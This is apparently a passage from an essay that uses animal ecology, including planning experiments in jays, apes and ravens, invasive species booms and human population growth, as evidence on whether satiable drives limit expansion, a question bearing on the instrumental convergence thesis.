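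### How sated animals can keep multiplying

Ecologists distinguish two ways predators respond when prey becomes more abundant. In the *functional response*, each predator eats more, up to a maximum. In the *numerical response*, the number of predators changes. The lecture *Functional and Numerical Response* traces this distinction to the ecologist C. S. Holling. Satiation limits the functional response, but extra food can still increase the number of predators.

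Suppose a predator takes two days to digest one prey animal, so about 180 a year satisfy its appetite. It needs 120 to stay alive and uses the other 60 to raise one surviving young. One adult in five dies each year. While prey is plentiful, the predator population grows by 80% a year. Ten predators become 189 after five years, and together they eat about 34,000 prey a year instead of 1,800, even though each still eats 180 and wants no more.

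To stop this growth, satiation would have to reduce breeding as well as eating. The drives to mate and to care for young usually subside only after they have produced another litter or brood. Being well fed also makes breeding more likely. Leptin, the hormone that reduces a mouse's hunger when it has plenty of fat, also helps it to breed. Mice without leptin are normally sterile as well as ravenous, and leptin injections can restore their fertility.

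## Whether animals can pursue expansion as a plan

A predator that has just eaten may have cubs to feed in three months. If it understood this, it would have a reason to secure more hunting ground today, even though it isn't hungry. The instrumental convergence thesis is about reasons of this kind. When animals leave resources untaken, that is evidence about the thesis only if they can work out what the resources would be good for.

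### Acting for a need that is still to come

Suppose that in autumn a well-fed fox finds a second wood full of rabbits. To defend that wood as part of a plan, it would have to represent a need it doesn't yet have, such as feeding its young in spring. It would also have to see that holding the wood now would help meet that need, and act on this while its present drives pushed it to sleep. An animal might have some of these abilities without the others.

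The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees in the 1910s, thought that they lived in a narrow stretch of time. Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler later proposed, more precisely, that animals other than humans cannot anticipate needs or drives they do not currently have. *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 1997) named this the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*. On this view, an animal may search its memory for water and even work out a route, but only when it is thirsty. A lion that has just eaten is therefore no threat to nearby zebras, though a human in the same state may still be planning to kill them.

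The hypothesis is compatible with animals thinking several steps ahead. Suddendorf and Corballis describe a chimpanzee, Julia, who had to choose between two keys in a transparent box. Each key opened another box with another key in it, and only one route ended in food. Julia learned to work out the route up to five steps ahead before picking her first key. But she wanted the food the whole time, so she was planning for a need she already felt.

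Suddendorf surveyed 73 leading researchers on primates and animal behaviour. Only five sent observations that they thought might contradict the hypothesis, and Suddendorf and Corballis judged that none clearly did. The evidence on both sides was mostly anecdotal, and experiments came later.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

Scrub-jays are convenient animals to test because they hide food and come back for it. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment that Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge published in 2007. They kept eight jays in cages with a room at each end. The birds went without food overnight and then spent two hours of the morning in one of the end rooms. They always found breakfast in one room and never in the other. In the evenings the jays got powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not store.

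After three mornings in each room, the jays received whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in either room. They put three times as many in the room without breakfast. Raby and colleagues ran a second experiment because the jays might merely have associated that room with hunger. This time both rooms had breakfast, with peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

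These results directly challenge the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the jays had food available before the evening test and apparently stored nuts for the next morning's hunger. They also had only one chance to store food, so they could not have learned from earlier attempts.

But the jays may just tend to spread each kind of food around. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) calls this *compensatory caching*. A bird that avoids storing peanuts where it has often found peanuts would pass both of Raby's tests without thinking about the morning. This habit could be useful in the wild, since a thief that raids one place would not get the whole supply of one food.

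Amodio and colleagues devised a schedule to separate the two explanations. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. If peanuts came on the first day, the pattern was as follows:

| Room | Food on its three days | Food due on its next turn | A planner should store | A compensating bird should store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
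| A | Peanut, macadamia, peanut | Macadamia | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| B | Macadamia, peanut, macadamia | Peanut | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| C | Peanut, macadamia, peanut | Macadamia | Peanuts | Macadamias |

The jays did neither, and spread their stores evenly across the rooms. Nine birds took part in this experiment. Eight of them did the same in a second experiment that alternated food with no food. These results don't refute planning in scrub-jays, which are a different species, and the schedule may have been too hard for a jay to follow. But Raby's result still has two explanations, and no later experiment favours planning over the other.

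In other experiments, researchers fed jays one food until they were tired of it and then let them store food. The birds came to store the food they would want later, even when they had little desire for it at the time. Amodio and colleagues point out that this happened over repeated trials, so the birds could have remembered which stores had turned out well and repeated those choices.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

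Jays naturally store food. A species that doesn't normally save tools or trade with people is a better test of general planning, because it is less likely to have evolved a special habit for the task.

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested bonobos and orangutans that had learned to get fruit out of an apparatus with a particular tool. They blocked the apparatus, let each ape take what it liked from a set of useful and useless objects, sent it to a waiting room, and cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return and use the tool, if it had taken it and brought it back.

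Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that the six apes succeeded in an average of seven of 16 trials, ranging from two to 15. An orangutan called Dokana did best. Mulcahy and Call then tested her and a bonobo called Kuno with a 14-hour delay. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, Kuno succeeded in eight of 12 trials, and Dokana also succeeded in more than half.

As a control, four other apes could earn food just by bringing back the right tool, with no apparatus to use it on. Two never did and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call inferred that apes carry a tool because they expect to use it, not merely because they associate it with food.

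In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath adapted such tests for ravens. They trained the birds to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token with a person for food. Later, in a different place, each bird chose from a tray that held the stone or token and three useless objects. The box or the person appeared after a delay. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small treat that the bird could eat at once, but choosing it meant losing the chance of a better reward.

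| Delay before the item was useful | Small treat on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

If the birds had chosen at random, they would have been correct 25% of the time without the treat and 20% with it. When the tray held the treat but neither stone nor token, they always took the treat. They also used what they saved, succeeding in 89% of the stone trials and 96% of the token trials after 17 hours.

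Kabadayi and Osvath rely mainly on two findings. Every bird chose the right item on its first trial in each task, before it had experienced the delay. The birds also resisted the treat more often when the wait for the better reward was short, which suggests that they took the delay into account. The study had only five ravens, and at most four took part in each task.

### Whether learning is enough

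The psychologist Daniel Povinelli doubted from the start that the apes had planned. As Science News reports, he pointed out that they had trained with the right tool and knew nothing about the others. Most of the apes also became consistent only about halfway through the trials, as he would expect if they were gradually learning to link the tool with grapes.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this objection with a computer model. A simulated animal in the model cannot imagine the future. It stores a value for each object and updates it whenever something follows:

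new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what comes next − old value)

Suppose the good reward is worth 6 and a raven learns the sequence of stone, box and food. The box comes just before the food, so the box gains value first, and the stone then gains value from the box. If both start at zero and we leave out the small cost of each action, their values rise like this:

| Rewarded trials | Value of the box | Value of the stone |
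|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 35 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Lind set the small treat's value at 2. The stone passes that value on the sixth trial, and from then on a bird that takes whatever it values most will usually pick the stone. The bird is only choosing what it prefers, though this can look like self-control for the sake of the future. The real ravens had 35 training trials with the token, so their correct first choices would be expected on this account.

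Lind ran the model on 500 simulated animals for each study and reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' better scores. The ravens had more training than the apes and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The model also explains the perfect scores in the last raven experiment, in which the birds could use the correct item immediately to get food. A simpler model, in which objects could not gain value from what followed them, failed to reproduce the results of either study.

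The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones. The model fit worst in the apes' control test, where it predicted that they would bring the tool back more often than they did. Lind suggests that the apes may not have noticed the connection between the tool and the food when they no longer had to use the tool. The model also doesn't cover the jays, because it doesn't represent changes in hunger.

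*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to other critics, defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no built-in predisposition. Lind answers that the model meets this definition. So part of the dispute is over whether the word "planning" implies imagining what will happen. Whether an animal can do that matters a good deal for instrumental convergence, because an animal that learns by Lind's rule can come to value a stone that has repeatedly led to food, but it can't work out that something it has never used would be helpful.

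Lind has shown that learning could produce these results, but not that it did. One of Lind's suggestions is to withhold rewards during the tests so that the animal can't learn as it goes along.

Even if the apes and ravens did plan, they may have been planning for a need they already felt. Mulcahy and Call used juice in one experiment so that hunger could not explain the result, but an ape may want juice at any time. *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (Bräuer and Call, 2015) describes a more relevant test, on squirrel monkeys that were not yet thirsty. The monkeys chose between a large and a small amount of food that would make them thirsty, and their water came back sooner if they took the small amount. They learned to take it, while rats kept choosing the large one. Critics replied that the monkeys could have learned this by trial and error.

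### Hoarding without a plan

An animal can provide for the future without thinking about it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, gives the example of squirrels. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts were a little more likely to survive the winter, and over many generations the urge became stronger and more common. A squirrel today may hide nuts just because it wants to, with no idea of winter, let alone of passing on its genes.

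The reasoning is sound for young squirrels, although the page includes no experiment showing what squirrels know. A squirrel born in spring has never been through a winter, so it can't be remembering one when it buries its first nuts. Suddendorf and Corballis say the same of animals preparing for their first hibernation. Scrub-jays sometimes hide stones when they have nothing suitable to store, which also looks more like an urge than a calculation.

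Such an urge can make an animal gather much more than it wants to eat that day, so hunger alone does not determine how much an animal takes. But the urge works only in circumstances like those in which it evolved. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* reports that they ignored plainly visible leaks that researchers had silenced. An animal that understood what a dam was for would have repaired the leaks. Similarly, an urge to bury nuts gives a squirrel no reason to seek anything else that would get it through the winter.

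### Building on what others have found

A group can also find new means without foresight. People rarely invent the tools they use, and instead learn from others who learned from others before them. *Cumulative culture* is the ability to build on earlier inventions in this way, until a group can do things that no member could have worked out alone. Many researchers thought that only humans had it.

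Two experiments published in 2024 made that harder to maintain. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box that they could open only by pushing one tab out of the way and then pushing another. No untrained bee opened it, even in colonies that had access to it over 24 days. The researchers taught some bees by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Five of the 15 bees that then foraged alongside these demonstrators learned the whole sequence without ever getting a reward for the first step.

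Van Leeuwen and colleagues found something similar in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They gave a machine that released peanuts to 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of them managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to do it.

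In both cases people invented the method. The experiments show that animals can learn from others what they don't discover for themselves, an ability that cumulative culture requires, but no bee or chimpanzee improved the method and passed the improvement on.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) accept that some animal traditions accumulate changes. They argue that human culture is distinctive because people can keep adding new kinds of behaviour, whereas an animal tradition can improve only until it exhausts a narrow set of possibilities. They suggest that this ability depends on keeping long sequences of steps in mind, with goals nested inside larger goals.

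If Morgan and Feldman are right, humans might take far more than other animals do without wanting much more. A chimpanzee that wants more fruit can look for another tree but can't plant an orchard, whereas people who like fruit just as much can plant one and leave it for their descendants to expand.

### What a better planner would do

Animal B stops at ten nuts because it wants no more. Suppose it needs ten every day and a winter of 100 days without nuts is coming. If B can't anticipate hunger, it will stop at ten in autumn however easy gathering becomes. If it can, it will store another 1,000, even though its appetite is the same.

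This exposes a weakness in the cost test. The B that lacks foresight takes no more nuts when they are easier to get, so the test would class it as a case of bounded motive. But it would take a hundred times as many if it understood what was coming, and foresight is a capability. So even if an animal takes no more than it wants today, we can infer little from that about how much a better planner with the same drives would take.

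The better planner, B, might still stop at some point, because it has a use for 1,000 extra nuts but no more. Animals that can't plan provide no evidence either way about how far a planner's needs would extend.

The benefits of rank may take months to arrive, and the longest delay that Mulcahy and Call set their apes was 14 hours. This is a problem for LeCun's argument that clever orangutans would dominate others if it were useful. Suddendorf and Corballis discuss Yeroen, a male chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who lost the top position and regained influence months later through an alliance with a younger male. Although this looks like a long-term plan for power, the primatologist Frans de Waal, who described it, thought that Yeroen might have acted without that goal in mind, much as teenagers challenge their parents without knowing why.

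If some animals can plan a little, however, how they use that ability is evidence about their motives. Bräuer and Call gave 25 apes wooden boards that they could split into sticks during the eight minutes before they got access to a row of eight tubes. Each stick could push out one grape and then was lost. The apes prepared sticks more often when all the tubes held grapes than when only one did or when the grapes lay within reach on a table. But even when all eight tubes held grapes, they made fewer than two sticks in advance on average, and they made no more when the researchers cut the time at the tubes from 120 seconds to 50.

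The apes wanted the grapes, because they kept making sticks once the tubes were open and often got most of the grapes. Some could make a stick in five to ten seconds, so they may not have needed to make a supply in advance. Alternatively, as Bräuer and Call suggest, they may have foreseen that they would need a stick but not how many.

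## Invasive species: what happens when outside limits are lifted

An animal can multiply far beyond its usual numbers without foresight if people take it somewhere with fewer obstacles. For most of its history the European rabbit lived only in Spain, Portugal and the south of France. People then carried it to other continents and to hundreds of islands, and it became a pest in most of those places. Moving a species to a new region lifts constraints on a much larger scale than the fenced plots at Kluane did. It can take the animals past an ocean and away from a predator and a disease all at once, while their drives stay the same.

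Suppose a species of deer lives at five per square kilometre in a country with wolves, and someone releases 20 of them on an island of 100 square kilometres with similar plants and no wolves. If wolves were limiting the deer's numbers at home, the island herd should pass 500 and keep growing until something else stops it, probably hunger. If the deer at home were refusing to breed when more crowded, the island herd should level off near 500 with plenty of food left.

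Under both explanations, the 20 deer will multiply quickly at first because they are not crowded on that island. Most invasions are famous for their rapid early growth, but we can't tell from it which limit was at work. The density the animals eventually reach is better evidence, provided the new land is comparable with the old.

### Leaving enemies behind

The *enemy release hypothesis* is that introduced species often thrive because they have left behind the predators, parasites and diseases that limited them at home. A few animals brought to a new region carry only some of their species' parasites, and some of those parasites can't complete their life cycles without another host that doesn't live there. The parasites already in the region are adapted to other animals.

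In a 2003 paper, Mark Torchin and colleagues compared the parasites of 26 animal species, from molluscs to mammals, in their native regions and in places where people had introduced them. UC Santa Barbara's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species* reports that, on average, a species has 16 kinds of parasite at home, brings fewer than three of them to a new region, and picks up about four there, so it ends up with fewer than half as many. A smaller share of the animals is also infected in the new region.

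In 2025 *Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals* confirmed that invasive mammals have fewer kinds of parasite in their new regions, but left open how much this had helped them to invade. Having fewer kinds doesn't prove that parasites were limiting a species at home, since one deadly kind may matter more than ten mild ones. The European green crab provides some evidence that parasites can limit a species at home. In Europe, parasitic barnacles castrate these crabs, and UC Santa Barbara reports that the crabs were small and rare where the barnacles were common, and large and abundant elsewhere.

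Some introduced animals escape few of their parasites. *Gyrodactylus spp. diversity in native and introduced minnow (Phoxinus phoxinus) populations* found about as many species of one group of parasitic flatworms on introduced minnows as on native ones. Parasites that need only one kind of host can travel with it more easily than those that need several.

A more direct test is to add an enemy. In 1950 Australian authorities released the myxoma virus, which came from South American relatives of the rabbit, to control European rabbits. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the virus reduced their numbers by over 90%. This shows that a disease can keep rabbits far below the density that their food and their tolerance of one another allow. It doesn't show that the rabbits had escaped the virus by moving to Australia, because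 the virus was new to European rabbits. Within two years the new limit had begun to weaken, because milder strains of the virus had appeared and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

### How fast a population spreads

Introduced animals also spread over new ground, often at a steady speed. Van den Bosch tells how a Czech prince enjoyed hunting muskrats in Alaska so much that he took five home and released them near Prague in 1905. Muskrats now live throughout Europe.

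Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, showed how to calculate the speed of such a spread. Suppose each muskrat wanders at random, equally likely to go in any direction. If none breed, they scatter around the point of release, and after t years the average of their squared distances from it is 4Dt, where D, the *diffusion coefficient*, measures how far the animals roam. If D is 100 square kilometres a year, a typical muskrat is 20 km away after one year but only 40 km after four, because random wanderers often double back.

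An animal that only wanders at random moves away from its starting point very slowly. Skellam imagined a wingless beetle that typically moves a yard a minute and never rests. After six months it would typically be only 500 yards away, and it would need a million six-month seasons to get 290 miles away.

Breeding changes this. If N₀ muskrats start at one point and multiply at rate r, the number per square kilometre at distance x is:

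density = N₀ · e^(rt) · e^(−x²/4Dt) / (4πDt)

The factor e^(rt) is the exponential growth described earlier, and the rest of the formula describes how the animals thin out with distance. The front is the distance at which there are just enough muskrats for people to notice them. The density at the front therefore stays the same as the front moves outwards, which means that growth must make up for thinning:

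rt = x²/4Dt

This leaves out the division by 4πDt, which makes less and less difference to the speed as time passes. Multiplying both sides by 4Dt gives x² = 4rDt², so x = 2t√(rD). The front moves at a constant speed:

speed = 2√(rD)

If r is 0.5 a year and D is 100, the front advances by 14 km a year. After a century it is about 1,400 km out, whereas a typical animal in a population that wandered without growing would be 200 km out. Doubling the speed requires quadrupling either r or D.

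If the front moves at a constant speed, the square root of the occupied area should rise in a straight line over time. Skellam tested this with maps of the muskrats' spread through central Europe, and the points fell close to such a line. *Diffusion Models* (Sharov 1995) compares the predicted and actual speeds. For muskrats, estimates of r range from 0.2 to 1.1 a year and estimates of D from 51 to 230 square kilometres a year, so the formula predicts between 6.4 and 31.8 km a year. The actual fronts moved at between 0.9 and 25.4 km a year. Sharov considers this a good match, but the predicted range is very wide and the slowest front moved at only a seventh of the lowest predicted speed, so the straight line seems better evidence. Many animals make more long journeys than random wandering would produce, which can speed up the front.

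The r in this formula is the growth rate when animals are few, because few animals live at the front even if the land behind it is full. So muskrats around Prague could have stopped increasing decades before the species stopped spreading.

The derivation does not require muskrats to want new territory, since each one is as likely to turn back towards Prague as to move away from it. Skellam applied the same reasoning to oaks, which had to travel some 600 miles to reach northern Britain after the last ice age. Even if they had 300 generations and each tree left nine million mature daughters, the daughters would have had to grow about half a mile from their parent. He concluded that birds such as rooks must have carried the acorns.

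### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer on St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea. They were emergency food for the crew of a radio station, who soon left. The reindeer had no predators, and thick mats of lichen, their winter food, covered much of the low ground. The biologist David Klein followed the herd and described its history in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968).

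| Year | Reindeer | Average growth since the last count | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | | 24 females and 5 males, all about a year old |
| 1957 | about 1,350 | 34% a year | Much heavier than reindeer in domestic herds |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 28% a year | About as heavy as reindeer in domestic herds |
| 1966 | 42 | | 41 females, 1 male and no young |

Nearly all of the 6,000 apparently died in the late winter of 1964. Klein found their skeletons lying in groups, with no fat left in the leg bones, which showed that they had starved. The size of the unborn calves indicated that their mothers had died in late February and March. The herd never recovered and later died out.

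Klein blamed a food shortage combined with a severe winter. By 1963 the reindeer had eaten so much lichen that it was no longer an important part of their winter diet. He also reported that fawns per 100 adult females had fallen from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, as expected if food was running short. Weather stations on other islands in the region recorded exceptional snow in early 1964.

Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argue that the weather alone was enough to cause the crash. They traced the figure of 75 fawns to a small sample that contained too many calves, and calculated that the true figure for 1957 was also about 60, so the herd was breeding as well just before the crash as it had six years earlier. They add that a herd running out of food should shrink over several years. On St Paul, another island in the Bering Sea, introduced reindeer took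 12 years to fall from their peak almost to nothing. By contrast, the caribou of Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic lost 83% of their number in one severe year, at a density of only 0.03 per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St Matthew.

The Bathurst caribou show that bad weather can destroy a herd that isn't crowded. But St Matthew did lose its lichen, and Miller and colleagues accept that food would eventually have limited the herd there. Klein later reconstructed the winter with two climatologists, and the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports their conclusion that deep, crusted snow kept the animals from food that was already scarce. Nobody can tell how many would have survived if the lichen had still been thick.

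The reindeer did not stop multiplying of their own accord. In the summer before the crash, the herd was still growing, at about 17% a year by Klein's estimate and perhaps 28% by that of Miller and colleagues. The 1963 herd was 200 times as large as the original one, but its members weighed no more than reindeer in domestic herds, which suggests that each animal was eating a fairly ordinary amount. The herd was eating far more than the original one mainly because it had more reindeer.

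### Introductions that fail

Anyone who looked only at famous invasions would overestimate how often release leads to rapid growth. Introduced animals often die out or form a small local population, but these outcomes get less attention than cases like the herd of 6,000 reindeer. Miller and colleagues mention that reindeer on St George, another Bering Sea island, stayed at relatively low densities.

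An introduced species can fail to spread even if nothing limits its drive to expand. It may escape its old enemies but meet new ones, or arrive in a climate that doesn't suit it. The particular animals released may also be poorly suited to the place, as was probably the case with Australia's first rabbits.

Rabbits came to Sydney with the first British settlers in 1788. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 90 recorded importations into mainland Australia before 1859. At least 30% of these included releases into the wild, but the rabbits either died out or stayed local. Most came from domestic stock, and observers described them as tame, with floppy ears and fancy colours.

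On Christmas Day 1859 a ship brought 24 rabbits to Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them on his estate. His family in England had caught six young wild rabbits and added seven that villagers kept in hutches, and the 13 apparently bred during the 80-day voyage. Within three years there were thousands. The rabbits spread at about 100 km a year, the fastest rate on record for an introduced mammal, and had reached the west coast by 1906.

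Sheep and cattle farmers had also cleared land for pasture, which gave rabbits a steady supply of food, and had killed many of their predators. If these changes alone had caused the spread, several of the older local populations should have begun to spread too. Alves and colleagues tested this by comparing the DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Fifty-seven of the 62 belonged to a single group that ranged across the continent, while the other five came from in or near Sydney and had separate origins. The large group's closest wild relatives lived in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught his rabbits, and its genetic diversity fell with distance from his estate.

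This is strong evidence that Austin's rabbits started the invasion. Which of their traits mattered is less clear. One rabbit from near Sydney had even more wild British ancestry than the invaders, yet its population had not spread, perhaps because Austin's rabbits had already occupied the surrounding land when it arrived. Wild rabbits differ from tame ones in body and behaviour; for example, they are more fearful. If fearfulness helped, the successful rabbits would have been those that more often stopped feeding and ran for cover.

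The rabbits spread so fast that people probably carried some of them ahead of the front, as they had often moved rabbits before. If 24 rabbits became 2,000 in three years, r was about 1.5. For the front to move 100 km a year at that growth rate, the spread equation requires a typical rabbit to end up about 80 km from its starting point within a year, which seems too far for ordinary wandering.

### Toads that became faster

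An invasive species' drives may change over many generations in a new region. Cane toads, brought to Australia in 1935, at first spread about 10 km a year. The University of Waikato reports that the front now advances about 50 km a year. Researchers tracking toads with miniature radio transmitters found that those at the front moved up to 1.8 km in a night.

In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues found that toads with longer legs moved faster and were the first to arrive in a new area. Their graph, reproduced in Freethought Blogs' *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006), shows that the toads' progress has clearly accelerated since 1935. Alford, Brown and colleagues, in *Comparisons through time and space suggest rapid evolution of dispersal behaviour*, explain why a spreading population should change in this way. The toads at the front have travelled furthest, and they breed mostly with one another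 because few others are there. If their young inherit whatever made them travel, each new generation at the front will tend to travel further.

Young toads raised in identical conditions still differed in leg length depending on where their parents came from, so at least part of the change is inherited. The environment may also explain some of the acceleration, because toads spread faster in hot, low-lying areas with many roads.

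By the spread equation, a fivefold rise in speed requires r times D to become 25 times as large. If the toads were breeding no faster, a typical toad would have to travel five times as far in a year as its ancestors. It could do this with longer legs, which would be an increase in capability, or a stronger urge to keep moving, which would be an increase in motive. The toads may well have evolved both. The early years of an invasion are therefore better evidence of the drives animals arrived with, and the later years show that selection can strengthen a drive when nothing limits it.

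### How often booms end in a crash

St Matthew's herd is a textbook example of *boom and bust*, in which an introduced population grows very large and then collapses. In *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues describe a long disagreement about how common this is. Williamson wrote in 1996 that it was "not common", and in 2004 Simberloff and Gibbons called spontaneous crashes "a minor phenomenon", but in 2009 Davis described decline after a period of dominance as common. In 2016 Aagaard and Lockwood found many collapses among introduced birds, counting a population as collapsed if it had fallen by 90% within ten years of its peak.

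Part of the disagreement comes from the way ecologists measure a collapse. They usually compare the highest count with a later low one. Suppose a population stays at about 1,000 for 20 years, but weather and counting errors make the yearly counts vary between 500 and 2,000. If a count of 2,000 comes before one of 500, the population will seem to have fallen by 75%. Strayer and colleagues tried this measure on simulated populations and found that it often showed severe collapses where there had been none. They conclude that some published collapses are probably exaggerated or didn't happen.

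Real collapses have many causes. Local predators may learn to eat the newcomer, or a later invader may displace it. Some invaders use up a resource that built up slowly, as when earthworms eat the leaf litter on a forest floor. People also trap, poison and infect invaders, which makes it hard to tell whether those populations would have collapsed anyway. Strayer and colleagues suspect that collapses are especially likely on islands and in lakes, where animals can't leave when food runs short, so what happened on St Matthew may be a poor guide to what happens on a continent.

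An invasive species' numbers don't always fall when its enemies return. Zebra mussels invaded the Hudson River in New York, and over the next 20 years the share that died each year rose from 46% to more than 99%, partly because crabs ate more of them. Their numbers didn't fall, because enough young mussels settled each year to replace those that died.

Recent work has not settled how often invasions collapse. In 2024 *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* described many exceptions to boom and bust. A group of marine worms first appeared in the Baltic Sea in 1985 but became abundant in most areas only in the mid-2000s. A small crustacean in the Gulf of Finland has stayed abundant since the late 1990s. In 2026 *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* still described the frequency of boom and bust as widely debated.

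To explain one kind of collapse, *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (2022) proposes that many invasive predators and grazers attack their food at a rate the local community can't sustain. Their populations should therefore grow fast, wipe out or severely deplete what they eat, and then stop growing. Competitors may later return and finish them off, so that the final decline seems unrelated to the earlier overeating. "Prudent" here means a low attack rate, not a choice to hold back. An attack rate that is sustainable at home, where the prey are used to the predator, may be ruinous elsewhere.

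### Growth without greater appetites

Ordinary, satiable drives to eat, mate and care for their young were enough for the herd on St Matthew to grow by about 30% a year. Where researchers know why introduced populations stopped growing, the cause was another outside limit, such as starvation, snow or a virus.

These cases fit less well with the idea that animals limit their numbers because they don't want to breed in a crowd. But reindeer and rabbits live in groups anyway, so large carnivores are a better test of this idea. Wallach and colleagues think that animals such as wolves limit their own numbers.

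Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes what happened when two pairs of wolves arrived in 1960 on an island with many deer and no other large predators. Four years later there were 13 wolves and far fewer deer. By 1968 one wolf remained, and deer survived only in a few areas of rough ground and dense cover. If the wolves were limiting their own numbers, they did not do so early enough to save their food supply. But an island may be an unfair test of a territorial animal, because wolves that lose a fight for territory cannot leave as they could on the mainland.

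## Human expansion: growing capability and falling birth rates

Rabbits and reindeer multiplied after people carried them past their usual limits. Humans mostly got past their own limits without such help, by learning to live in new habitats, grow food, and burn coal and oil. About four million people were alive at the end of the last ice age. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) reports a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion today. That growth suggests that limited capability had been holding humans back. But in more than half of all countries, women now have too few children to keep the population steady, and food shortage isn't the reason.

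### New habitats before new continents

Humans left Africa several times before the migration of about 50,000 years ago, from which people outside Africa get most of their ancestry. The earlier migrants left little or no genetic trace in anyone alive today. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, asked whether people had become able to live in more kinds of places before the later migration.

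Researchers collected 479 dated finds of human occupation in Africa, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, and matched each with the reconstructed climate and vegetation of its time. They then compared a model in which people always used the same kinds of habitat with one in which the kinds they used could change. Older sites are rarer, so they ran the comparison on 100 random samples with finds spread evenly over time. In 91 of these samples, the evidence strongly supported the model in which habitat use could change. From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of both forests and deserts, and during a second expansion that began about 29,000 years ago they came to occupy every ecosystem in Africa.

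The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Before Dispersing out of Africa, Humans Learned to Thrive in Diverse Habitats* (2025) adds that earlier migrants seem to have left during wet periods, when the deserts were easier to cross. Later migrants had a harder route and still succeeded. According to *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans*, people had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, high latitudes by 32,000 and North America by about 16,000.

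No single invention explains the change, since complex weapons and symbolic objects are older. Hallett and colleagues write of a growing "preference" for forest and desert, but archaeological sites only show where people lived. In their own theoretical model, people settle the best land first, and harsher land becomes worth settling as the good land fills up, without any change in what people want. They also warn that the use of more habitats doesn't prove that there were more people, because deserts can support only a few.

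### More people, more inventions

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assembled estimates of the world's population over a million years. The earliest estimate is of the population of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and all the estimates for dates before 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology.

| Year | People (millions) | Yearly growth in the period that followed |
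|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

At the growth rate of 10,000 BC, the human population would have taken about 15,000 years to double. At the rate of the 1960s, it would have taken about 34 years, much the same as for Darwin's elephants. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, gives the usual explanation that medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. People in the 1960s are unlikely to have been hundreds of times keener to have children than people in 10,000 BC.

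Kremer's model explains why growth sped up. It starts with the amount that people can produce on a fixed area of land:

output = A · p^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is the number of people, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is less than 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and output per head falls as the land fills up. Kremer assumes that people multiply when output per head is above a certain level, ȳ, and decline when it is below. The population therefore settles at:

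p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

This is a carrying capacity that rises with technology. If α is two-thirds and an invention doubles what any given number of people can produce, the population can grow eightfold before output per head falls back to its original level.

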